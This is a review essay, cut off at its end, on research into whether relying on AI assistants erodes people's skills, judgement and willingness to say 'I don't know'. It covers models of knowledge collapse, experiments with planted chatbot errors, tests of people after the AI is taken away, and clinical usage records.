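Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people had similar fears about earlier technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful. Because so many of these predictions failed, Kallel and El Louadi think people should be slower to believe the next one. They add that agentic AI may be different because it can replace reasoning, while writing stored the results of it.

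### Other kinds of feedback

In the basic collapse model, the AI's accuracy never changes, but its advice becomes useless because people no longer have the general knowledge to apply it. AI might also get worse when people contribute less, because developers train new models on what people write. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) models people who can do their share of a joint task themselves, use AI or do nothing. As AI-generated text fills the training data, later models lose accuracy and variety. Unusual material disappears first, which might include a drug interaction that appears in only a few documents. The harm to people depends on how severe the deterioration is and how strong their incentive to do the work would have been without AI.

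All these models include some harmful feedback, so it isn't surprising that they can produce harm. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows AI to strengthen human thinking as well as weaken it. The model tracks *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and *crystallized intelligence*, people's accumulated knowledge and skills. The AI's capability changes how each kind of intelligence develops and how much it contributes to the other.

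People's abilities can improve or decline depending on these influences. In one set of conditions, fluid reasoning contributes less and less to learning until the stable level of ability disappears. In another, accumulated knowledge begins to hold back fresh reasoning, and the two abilities can rise and fall in a lasting cycle. Jolakoski and colleagues treat irreversible decline as a hypothesis and say that long-term evidence is still limited. Their model is a useful contrast because its input values determine whether AI helps or harms, and nobody has yet measured those values over many years.

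### How researchers could test the models

Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate the quantities in their model. Researchers would follow people through many similar tasks, recording which ones they delegate and how well they do. They would also need to assign some tasks at random for people to do without AI, because people may keep the easy ones for themselves, and skill can't be measured from those alone. If the model is right, people who start on opposite sides of the boundary will diverge in skill and habits, even if they were nearly the same at first. Huang and Vishnoi have so far illustrated the method only with artificial data. Experiments on what happens after people lose access to AI can estimate some of the same quantities, but most are too short to show the skill and habits people eventually settle into.

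To test the collapse model, Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying organisations that introduce AI at different times, and comparing how much their staff contribute to shared knowledge before and after. A fall in contributions to one website wouldn't be enough evidence, because people might have moved the same discussions to private channels. If people used the time they saved to solve harder problems and published the results, the model's central mechanism would fail. Even a well-designed study would mainly measure the short-run response, whereas whether knowledge collapses depends on the elasticity after professional habits and rules have adapted, which may take decades.

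## Experiments on how people use AI answers that may be wrong

In the models, people stop checking because they know how often the AI is wrong and how much effort a check takes. Real users seldom know either. To measure how many wrong answers people accept in practice, researchers run experiments in which they control when the AI is wrong.

Researchers usually give participants questions with known answers. One group works alone, and another can ask a chatbot. The researchers have secretly set up the chatbot to make a plausible mistake on some questions, chosen at random, and to answer the rest correctly. If the second group does better than the first when the chatbot is right and worse when it is wrong, the chatbot's answers must have changed theirs.

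Choosing at random which answers are wrong matters because chatbots tend to make mistakes on hard questions, which people would often get wrong anyway. But planted mistakes may differ from the ones people meet in ordinary use, so some researchers study the errors the AI makes on its own. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments of both kinds. Buçinca and colleagues gave people incorrect suggestions about nutrition, while Bean and colleagues planted no errors and had members of the public use language models to identify the condition in ten clinical scenarios.

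### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with planted mistakes and 1,372 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance. They adapted seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

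Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short supporting explanation. The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory, and those with the chatbot asked it about just over half of the questions. When they asked, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

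The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that many people would have given on their own. The change in accuracy is a better measure:

| Share of correct answers | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

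In the first experiment, people with the chatbot also rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition or deliberation. They use the term *cognitive offloading* only when the person keeps thinking about the task. They couldn't observe what participants were thinking, so they inferred the difference from cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted following the chatbot as surrender and overriding it with the right answer as offloading. Surrender made up 73% of these cases and offloading 20%. In the remaining 7%, people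 rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. Under this method, a participant who thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its answers uncritically, while those who did well on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to.

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. On a question answered without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under time pressure, participants who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of questions right when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong. So hurried people with a correct chatbot did better than unhurried people without one, though these regular users had chosen to use it and may have differed in other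 ways.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, while the others did so 20% of the time. Because the same participants received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback like this is also rare outside a laboratory.

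The bonus and feedback improved unaided work even more. People scored lower with a wrong chatbot than they did alone, by 12 points without the bonus and feedback and by 19 points with them. This comparison is rough because the unaided figures come from a single question per person. People who received the bonus and feedback caught more of the chatbot's mistakes, but they still missed many that they would probably not have made alone.

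### Whether following the chatbot was unreasonable

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and that it may even be the best choice when a system is statistically better than the person using it. Their own figures support this. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way however often it was right, access would help on average whenever its accuracy *a* satisfied

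25.2*a* > 14.3(1 − *a*),

which means whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. The actual chatbot was right about half the time, so even with its planted mistakes it raised average accuracy by about 5 points. One that was right 95% of the time would raise it by about 23.

The participants also had good reason to expect the chatbot to be reliable, because current models solve these puzzles easily. They could have discovered during the experiment that it wasn't, but only the group given feedback learned for certain when their answers were wrong. The results are therefore better evidence that people fail to notice bad answers than that they were foolish to ask the chatbot.

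### Giving up "I don't know"

Participants in those experiments were either right or wrong, but in ordinary life people can also admit that they don't know, which often leads them to a better source. A patient who realises she doesn't know whether two drugs are safe to take together will probably call a pharmacist.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

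The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer. In the experiments with money at stake, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and did neither if they declined.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: recorded answers on request | 44% | 3% | | |
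| 2: confidence rating after each question | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminders of the money | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to the chatbot nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people asked for its advice or simply saw it on the screen. Without money at stake, people who had no AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly and people who had it answered 9.2% correctly, so the chatbot must have led some people away from correct answers. In the second experiment, average confidence on a 100-point scale rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it. The drop in "I don't know" answers explains little of that rise. Even if every "I don't know" had come with zero confidence, the other answers without AI would have averaged only about 36.

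Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on advice from humans, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when averaging it with their own would serve them better.

Putting money at stake restored some independent judgement. In the second experiment, it reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the chatbot from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six, and raised their accuracy from 10% to 17%. Combined with reminders, it also made them a little more willing to decline. Money had a similar, modest effect on declining whether or not people had AI in all three experiments that tested this, although the researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect. AI itself had a very large effect on declining, regardless of whether money was at stake.

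The payments give an estimate of how much money the AI's advice cost participants. In the second experiment, participants with money at stake but no AI got 33% of questions right, declined 21% and got about 46% wrong, losing about 1.3 cents per question. Those with AI got 17% right, declined 2% and got about 81% wrong, losing 6.4 cents per question, so they would have been better off declining every question.

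The participants' average confidence was 73.5, and someone with that chance of being right should answer, since answering is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 50%. So they may have weighed the risk sensibly but badly overestimated the chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, their results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the advice was usually wrong, and their past experience of chatbots may have been good. Their mistake resembles that of a patient who relies on a chatbot's high average accuracy when she asks about a rare pair of drugs.

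Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. Newer models already answer most of these film questions correctly much of the time, though GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest one. If people with a better model also stop admitting ignorance, they will often be right to do so, but when the model is wrong, they will have lost the same prompt to look elsewhere.

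### When people could have checked

In those experiments, participants had no easy way to check the film answers. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of overreliance because the right answer was always available in a video lasting no more than five minutes.

The 917 participants answered questions about news videos in three rounds. One group had only the videos, and a second also had an assistant, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos. A third group had the same assistant, but in the last round the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers. This imitates the familiar situation in which a reliable source becomes unreliable without warning.

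Many participants never watched the part of the video that contained the answer. For the longer videos, those who skipped it were right about 50% of the time without AI, 85% with the helpful assistant and about 20% with the deceptive one. Among participants who watched the relevant part, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. Watching may not account for the whole difference, because participants chose whether to watch and those who did may have been more careful in general. Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition.

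A minority of people became suspicious. For the short videos, after asking the assistant, people checked 8% of answers against the video when the assistant was helpful and 16% when it was deceptive. For the longer videos, the share rose from 10% to 14%.

Over the three rounds, participants increasingly asked the assistant without watching the relevant part of the video. The share of such answers rose by 15 points for short videos and 17 for long ones. Møller and colleagues attribute the later errors partly to trust that people formed while the assistant was helpful. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group whose assistant was wrong from the start, so it can't show how much the good first rounds contributed. The whole session was planned to last about 20 minutes, which may be long enough to form a habit but not to lose the ability to watch a video. By the three tests in the first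 section, participants failed to check the assistant's answers but did not become dependent on it, because they could still manage without it as well as before.

Psychologists described similar behaviour long before chatbots. In research on automated aids, *complacency* means paying less attention to a system as trust in it grows. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work in 2010. The related term *automation bias* covers errors of commission, such as following a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, such as missing something because the system didn't point it out. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for accuracy, which fits the effect of payment in the film experiments.

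In most chatbot experiments, researchers put wrong information in the answers. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied omissions instead in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. They asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, had GPT-4 write a plan for each event, and then deleted a key step. Participants who used the AI's plan wrote more detailed plans of their own but didn't notice the missing step. In a second experiment, the researchers gave advice to a random subset of 300 people, which raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. A missing step is harder to notice than a false statement because nothing on the screen looks wrong. A patient could miss a similar omission if a chatbot correctly answered her question about two drugs but didn't mention that a third one she takes is dangerous with both.

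### Errors that nobody planted

Experiments with an AI's natural errors show somewhat milder effects. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined the questions on which a model was least confident. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Yet the wrong suggestions didn't make them less accurate than people without AI. The questions were hard, and even participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 29% of the time, so the wrong suggestions replaced few correct answers.

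Errors that models make naturally can still do harm. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study, found that the kinds of assistance that helped people most when the model was right also hurt them most when it was wrong.

Some people rely on AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered quiz questions with AI help. When teams started with a correct answer, the AI misled them only 1.7% of the time. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to correct them. These teams had their own answer to compare with the AI's, whereas someone who asks a chatbot first may never form one. Skill at quizzes didn't predict skill at using AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice.

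These results and the planted-error experiments suggest that the harm from wrong AI answers depends heavily on what people could have done alone. If a user knows a subject well, an AI error can lead her to abandon a correct answer, but she is also better able to notice the error.

### Whether better AI makes people less careful

These experiments all compared right answers with wrong ones. None of them told people that one AI was generally more accurate than another and then compared how carefully they worked, which is what the models in the previous section are about. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 field experiment by Dell'Acqua, is the early landmark on that question. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, and asked the recruiters to select candidates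 on mathematical ability alone, so he could score every decision.

He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. He told them how accurate their AI was and had them practice with it on eight applications, with feedback. They then judged 32 applications without feedback, for a bonus of up to $20 based on their accuracy.

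Dell'Acqua expected recruiters to make worse decisions with the 85% accurate AI than with the 75% accurate one. In his model, a recruiter can either follow the AI or put in effort that always reveals the right answer. As with the pharmacist in the previous section, a better AI can make that effort no longer worthwhile, and more mistakes then get through.

The results fit this prediction only in part:

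| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Almost perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Extra seconds per application, compared with no AI | | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than recruiters with the 75% AI. They spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, who averaged 20 seconds. So the weaker AI slowed people down, perhaps because they saw a need to check it, and the better AI didn't make them less attentive than they would have been alone. The other measure of effort, how many times recruiters clicked to read more of an application, barely differed between the two AI groups.

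The difference in correct decisions, 75% against 74%, could easily be chance (the *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two AIs had the same effect, is about 0.5). The group with the weaker AI did better on a second measure, which also included recruiters' confidence in each decision, with a *p*-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the analysis. Dell'Acqua had preregistered both measures. The advantage came mainly from experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to use their own judgement, though this hurt them when the AI was almost perfect.

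Collins (2024) points out in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it. They were right 74% of the time because they overruled it when they shouldn't have. This is a serious problem for the idea that they had "fallen asleep at the wheel", since recruiters who accepted every AI answer would have scored 11 points higher. The model's assumption that effort guarantees the right answer also did not hold, since recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

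Collins also notes that the instructions described the two AIs with different words as well as different percentages. They said that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that these words mattered more than the percentages, and doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate if the words and percentages were varied separately. He thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to replicate.

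Other research supports parts of the idea. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people typically relied more on an AI they perceived as highly accurate. Dell'Acqua cites work by Edward Glaeser and colleagues on restaurant inspections, in which an algorithm helped but a more sophisticated one added no further benefit. He suggests that inspectors may have paid less attention with the better algorithm, though there could be other reasons.

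More reliance on a better AI isn't necessarily carelessness. A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) helps to separate the two. Suppose a person is right with probability *p* before seeing the AI's advice, and the AI is right with probability *a*. Let *H* be how often she accepts correct advice when her own answer is wrong, and *F* how often she accepts wrong advice when her own answer is right. If their errors are independent, her final accuracy is

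*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*aH*.

A hypothetical pharmacist is right 70% of the time alone and judges advice very well, with an *H* of 0.9 and an *F* of 0.1. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, she is right about 90% of the time (0.56 + 0.126 + 0.216). If she switches to an AI that is right 85% of the time and starts accepting everything, her accuracy falls to 85%. If she judged advice poorly, with an *H* of 0.6 and an *F* of 0.4, she would be right only 79% of the time with the first AI, and accepting everything from the second would improve her accuracy. A better AI can therefore lower final accuracy by making a person careless only if that person was more accurate with the earlier AI than the AI was alone. The recruiters with the 75% AI were right 75% of the time, so on average they had improved on its accuracy by almost nothing.

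Researchers could test this more directly by giving people AIs of different accuracy, planting the same mistakes in each, and counting how many people catch. If people with the better AI missed more of these mistakes, the better AI would have made them less careful. This test is difficult with an AI as reliable as current ones are on many questions. If the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study had been wrong 1% of the time, fewer than 100 of the 9,593 answers they collected would have involved a chatbot mistake, and about 93% of participants, who had seven questions each, would never have encountered one. This is partly why researchers use AIs that fail so often, but frequent failures also give participants far more chances to become suspicious than someone whose chatbot has been right for months. To study people like that, researchers would have to let participants use a reliable AI for weeks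 before planting a mistake.

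## Experiments that test people after the AI is taken away

Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer may still be able to find the right one. For example, the participants whom an assistant misled about news videos could have watched the videos instead. To learn whether using AI leaves people less able to manage without it, researchers take the AI away and test them.

People may keep performing well with AI even if they can do little alone, so their assisted performance can't show how dependent they are. In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign some people to practise with AI and others to practise without it, then give everyone the same test without AI.

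If the people who practised with AI do worse on the test, they may have lost a skill, failed to learn one that the others learned, or stopped trying. Researchers can't tell which from the test score alone.

### Failing to learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment consisted of four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms in Turkey in autumn 2023. One group practised without AI. A second used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, through a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a tutor, giving hints without directly revealing the answer.

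The table sets the average grade of the students without AI at 100 in each row:

| | No AI | Plain chatbot | Tutor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any AI available | 100 | 148 | 227 |
| Later test, without AI | 100 | 83 | about 100 |

Students with the plain chatbot did much better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on the test. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students had used the chatbot as a crutch. The tutor version more than doubled practice grades, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that its users only matched the students without AI on the test. A school that looked only at practice grades would have judged both tools successful, though neither taught students more than ordinary practice did. Still, the tutor version shows that students can get a lot of help in practice without doing worse when the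 help is removed.

The students who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school where some of the researchers work.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied adults learning something they might need for work. Its 52 participants were programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Everyone could search the web, and a random half could also consult a GPT-4o chat assistant, which would write the complete solution if asked. Afterwards they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

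The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, though 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.74. This is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. None of the programmers had used Trio before, so the lower scores clearly reflect a failure to acquire a skill rather than the loss of one.

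The AI group did not save much time in exchange, and the difference in average completion time was small enough to be due to chance. Everyone in that group did finish both tasks, however, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people without AI learned to do this by making mistakes. That group made a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and some of those errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming. If it holds, the AI most weakened the skill that a programmer would use to check AI-written code.

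### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant:

| What they did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
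| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people who used the AI to understand the code averaged 69%, and the other 12 averaged 33%. All 24 averaged 51%, which implies that the group without AI averaged roughly 66%. So those who tried to understand the code seem to have learned about as much as people without AI, while the others learned about half as much. Even the four who had the AI write everything finished only three or four minutes sooner than the average person without it.

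This table is not enough to recommend that every learner ask conceptual questions, because the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant. A programmer who asks how a library works may be more curious or more able than one who pastes in the code, and might have scored well anyway. The Turkish experiment gives better support for the same idea, because the researchers randomly assigned which students would get hints and which could get full answers.

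Experiments with chat assistants may also understate how much newer tools harm learning. Some programmers spent several minutes composing a single question, and Shen and Tamkin suggest that this effort may have helped them learn. An AI agent that writes and tests a whole program from one instruction requires much less effort. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, but they didn't test any.

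### Giving up

People may choose not to try problems they could solve. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured this by letting participants skip questions. The researchers recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

Participants in the AI group could consult GPT-5 while they worked through practice problems. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The first two experiments used fractions, and the third used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American university entrance test.

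| Results on the final three problems | Correct, after AI | Correct, no AI | Effect size | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is unreliable, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying from GPT-5. In all, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which probably left more weak participants in the AI group.

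In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a short test that everyone took without AI before the practice stage. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The drop in accuracy on fractions has therefore held up, though it is modest, but the evidence that people give up more is much weaker. That evidence is stronger in the reading experiment, though far fewer people took part.

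GPT-5 always had the correct solution, so errors in the AI's answers can't explain these results. Errors are harder to rule out as a cause for the Turkish students, because GPT-4 sometimes gave wrong answers. A more accurate AI would have prevented those errors, but it would not have given Liu's participants any more practice.

Skipped questions count as wrong, so the accuracy figures partly measure giving up. In the reading experiment, the AI group got 13 percentage points fewer questions right and skipped 7 points more. If people would have answered all the extra skipped questions correctly, skipping would account for about half the gap, and the same holds for the fraction experiments. The rest of the gap comes from wrong answers, some of which may also reflect a lack of effort.

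It is uncertain how far this would extend to work that people care about. Participants knew that their payment didn't depend on how many questions they answered correctly. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a bonus and feedback greatly improved even the work people did without AI. Incentives could also change how readily people give up after losing an AI, since a pharmacist checking a child's prescription has better reasons to persist than someone doing fractions for a few dollars.

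Some of the skipping may also have come from annoyance at losing a useful tool. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this in the second and third experiments by also taking something away from the other group. But that group lost only either a panel of worked solutions they had already seen or some general reading tips, which few people would miss much.

Liu and colleagues offer two other explanations. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that a problem should take seconds, so working alone seems harder than before. Each use of the AI would then make the next one more tempting. Alternatively, people who never struggle with a problem may not find out that they can solve it. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

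In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked members of the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later got 65% of the test problems right. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification got 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the group without AI. This again suggests that hints are harmless, but comparing people by how they chose to use the AI is risky. The remaining 12% reported not using it at all, yet they got 89% right, well above the group that had no AI. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although the groups' scores on the earlier test had not differed significantly.

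### Losing a skill people already had

In the second experiment, people who asked GPT-5 for answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the test before practice, while people without AI scored 1 point higher. The drop may reflect missed practice rather than a loss of the fraction skills most adults learned at school. The early test contained only one-step problems, but two of the three final problems had more steps. People without AI had just worked through 11 problems, most of them similarly difficult, and one of those reappeared on the final test.

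Bastani, Shen, Liu and their colleagues compared AI users only with people who practised, so their experiments can't show whether using AI did harm beyond the missed practice. Adding a third group that spent the practice time on something unrelated would help to settle this. If the AI users did worse than this group on the final test, using AI would have harmed them in some further way, but if they did as well, they would only have missed some practice.

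Other research has found that the benefits of AI end when the AI is taken away, which is different from finding that people lost skills. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI helped people with writing tasks such as Facebook posts and performance reviews, but the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who gave AI to consultants without technical training so that they could do data science. The consultants could no longer do it once the AI was gone, and Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. A consultant like this may not have lost any skill, but if she takes a job doing data science, she depends on the AI to keep it.

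*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) drew much attention because it addressed whether heavy use of AI dulls an established ability. Its 54 participants wrote essays in three sessions, 18 using ChatGPT, 18 using a search engine and 18 using no tools. The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG) and estimated how strongly activity in different brain areas was connected. In a fourth session, people from the ChatGPT group wrote without it, and people who had used no tools wrote with it. Only 18 people across both groups completed this session. The four sessions took place over four months.

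In the first three sessions, connectivity was strongest in people who used no tools and weakest in people who used ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also had more trouble quoting their own essays and felt less ownership of them. After the switch, those who had given up ChatGPT showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign of lower engagement. They call the accumulating effects *cognitive debt*. Storey instead applies the term to software teams that gradually stop understanding their own system, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes.

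Much of this evidence describes people while they still had ChatGPT. Their difficulty quoting sentences a chatbot had written is unsurprising and doesn't show that their memory had become worse. Only the fourth session tested people without the AI, and fewer than 18 of its participants had switched from ChatGPT to working without it.

In *Comment on*, a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) list many problems with the study. They calculate that its design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses on the EEG data, and it isn't clear how they chose these or corrected for running so many. If 1,000 tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50 will look significant even if there is no real effect.

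The critics also question what the brain measurements mean. A "significant connection" in the study is a link between two electrodes that was stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer of these connections doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Lower connectivity could reflect a different strategy, shifts in attention or less motivation.

The fourth session in particular has problems. Participants wrote on topics they had already written about, and no group did so with the same tool as before, so practice may have affected the results. The preprint also reports in one place that people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than those who had just started using it, and in another place reports the opposite.

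People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as people who used nothing, which also fits poorly with the idea of a debt that grows with outside help. Stanković and colleagues' comment is itself a preprint, and Kosmyna and colleagues could answer some of its points by reporting their methods more fully, though not the point about the small sample. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* likewise reported that scientists were warning against reading too much into the study. The study gives some reason to think that people put less thought into an essay when ChatGPT helps to write it, but it is weak evidence that their ability to write suffers afterwards.

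### Months and years of use

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI. Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered concepts the programmers had used only minutes earlier, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Neither experiment can show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

The effect might fade quickly. An annoyed participant calms down, and a programmer who learned little about Trio in an hour can learn it the following week when something breaks. Or the effect might build up, since a student who never masters fractions will find algebra harder and have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. We can't tell which is more likely by scaling up the results of a short session. Someone who scores 6 points lower after 15 minutes with an AI will not score 24 points lower after an hour. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person's skill can even rise at first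 and fall later, so a short experiment could show an improvement when longer use would reduce skill.

Some studies cover longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who used AI for coursework did worse afterwards, and the difference lasted. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily do for them, and they later did worse on questions that tested what they remembered. These questions were supervised, so the scores measure unaided performance. But the students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and much else changed in schools over those ten years. The observational study of colonoscopy, which followed doctors with an established skill, has the same problem.

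*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but not on the scale at which people now use AI, and that AI companies' usage records have the scale but don't show what people could do without the AI. For example, a company could see that a programmer had stopped asking basic questions about Trio without knowing whether she had learned the answers or had begun handing the whole task to the AI.

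A randomised trial lasting years would fill the gap most directly, but it would need a group of people who stayed away from AI. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers made the ban more explicit in the second pilot, and about 25% still used it. They switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to make sure that people complied for an hour. Researchers could hardly watch people that closely for years, and if much of the comparison group started using AI, the trial would underestimate AI's effect on people's skills.

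## Evidence from clinics, workplaces and usage records

Hospitals, Go associations and websites keep records of people's work over months and years, so researchers can compare records from before and after AI arrived. These records describe work with real stakes. But researchers did not randomly assign who would start using AI or when, so anything else that changed at the same time might explain a difference.

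### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better protection against cancer. Detection software analyses the camera's video and marks suspicious spots on the screen.

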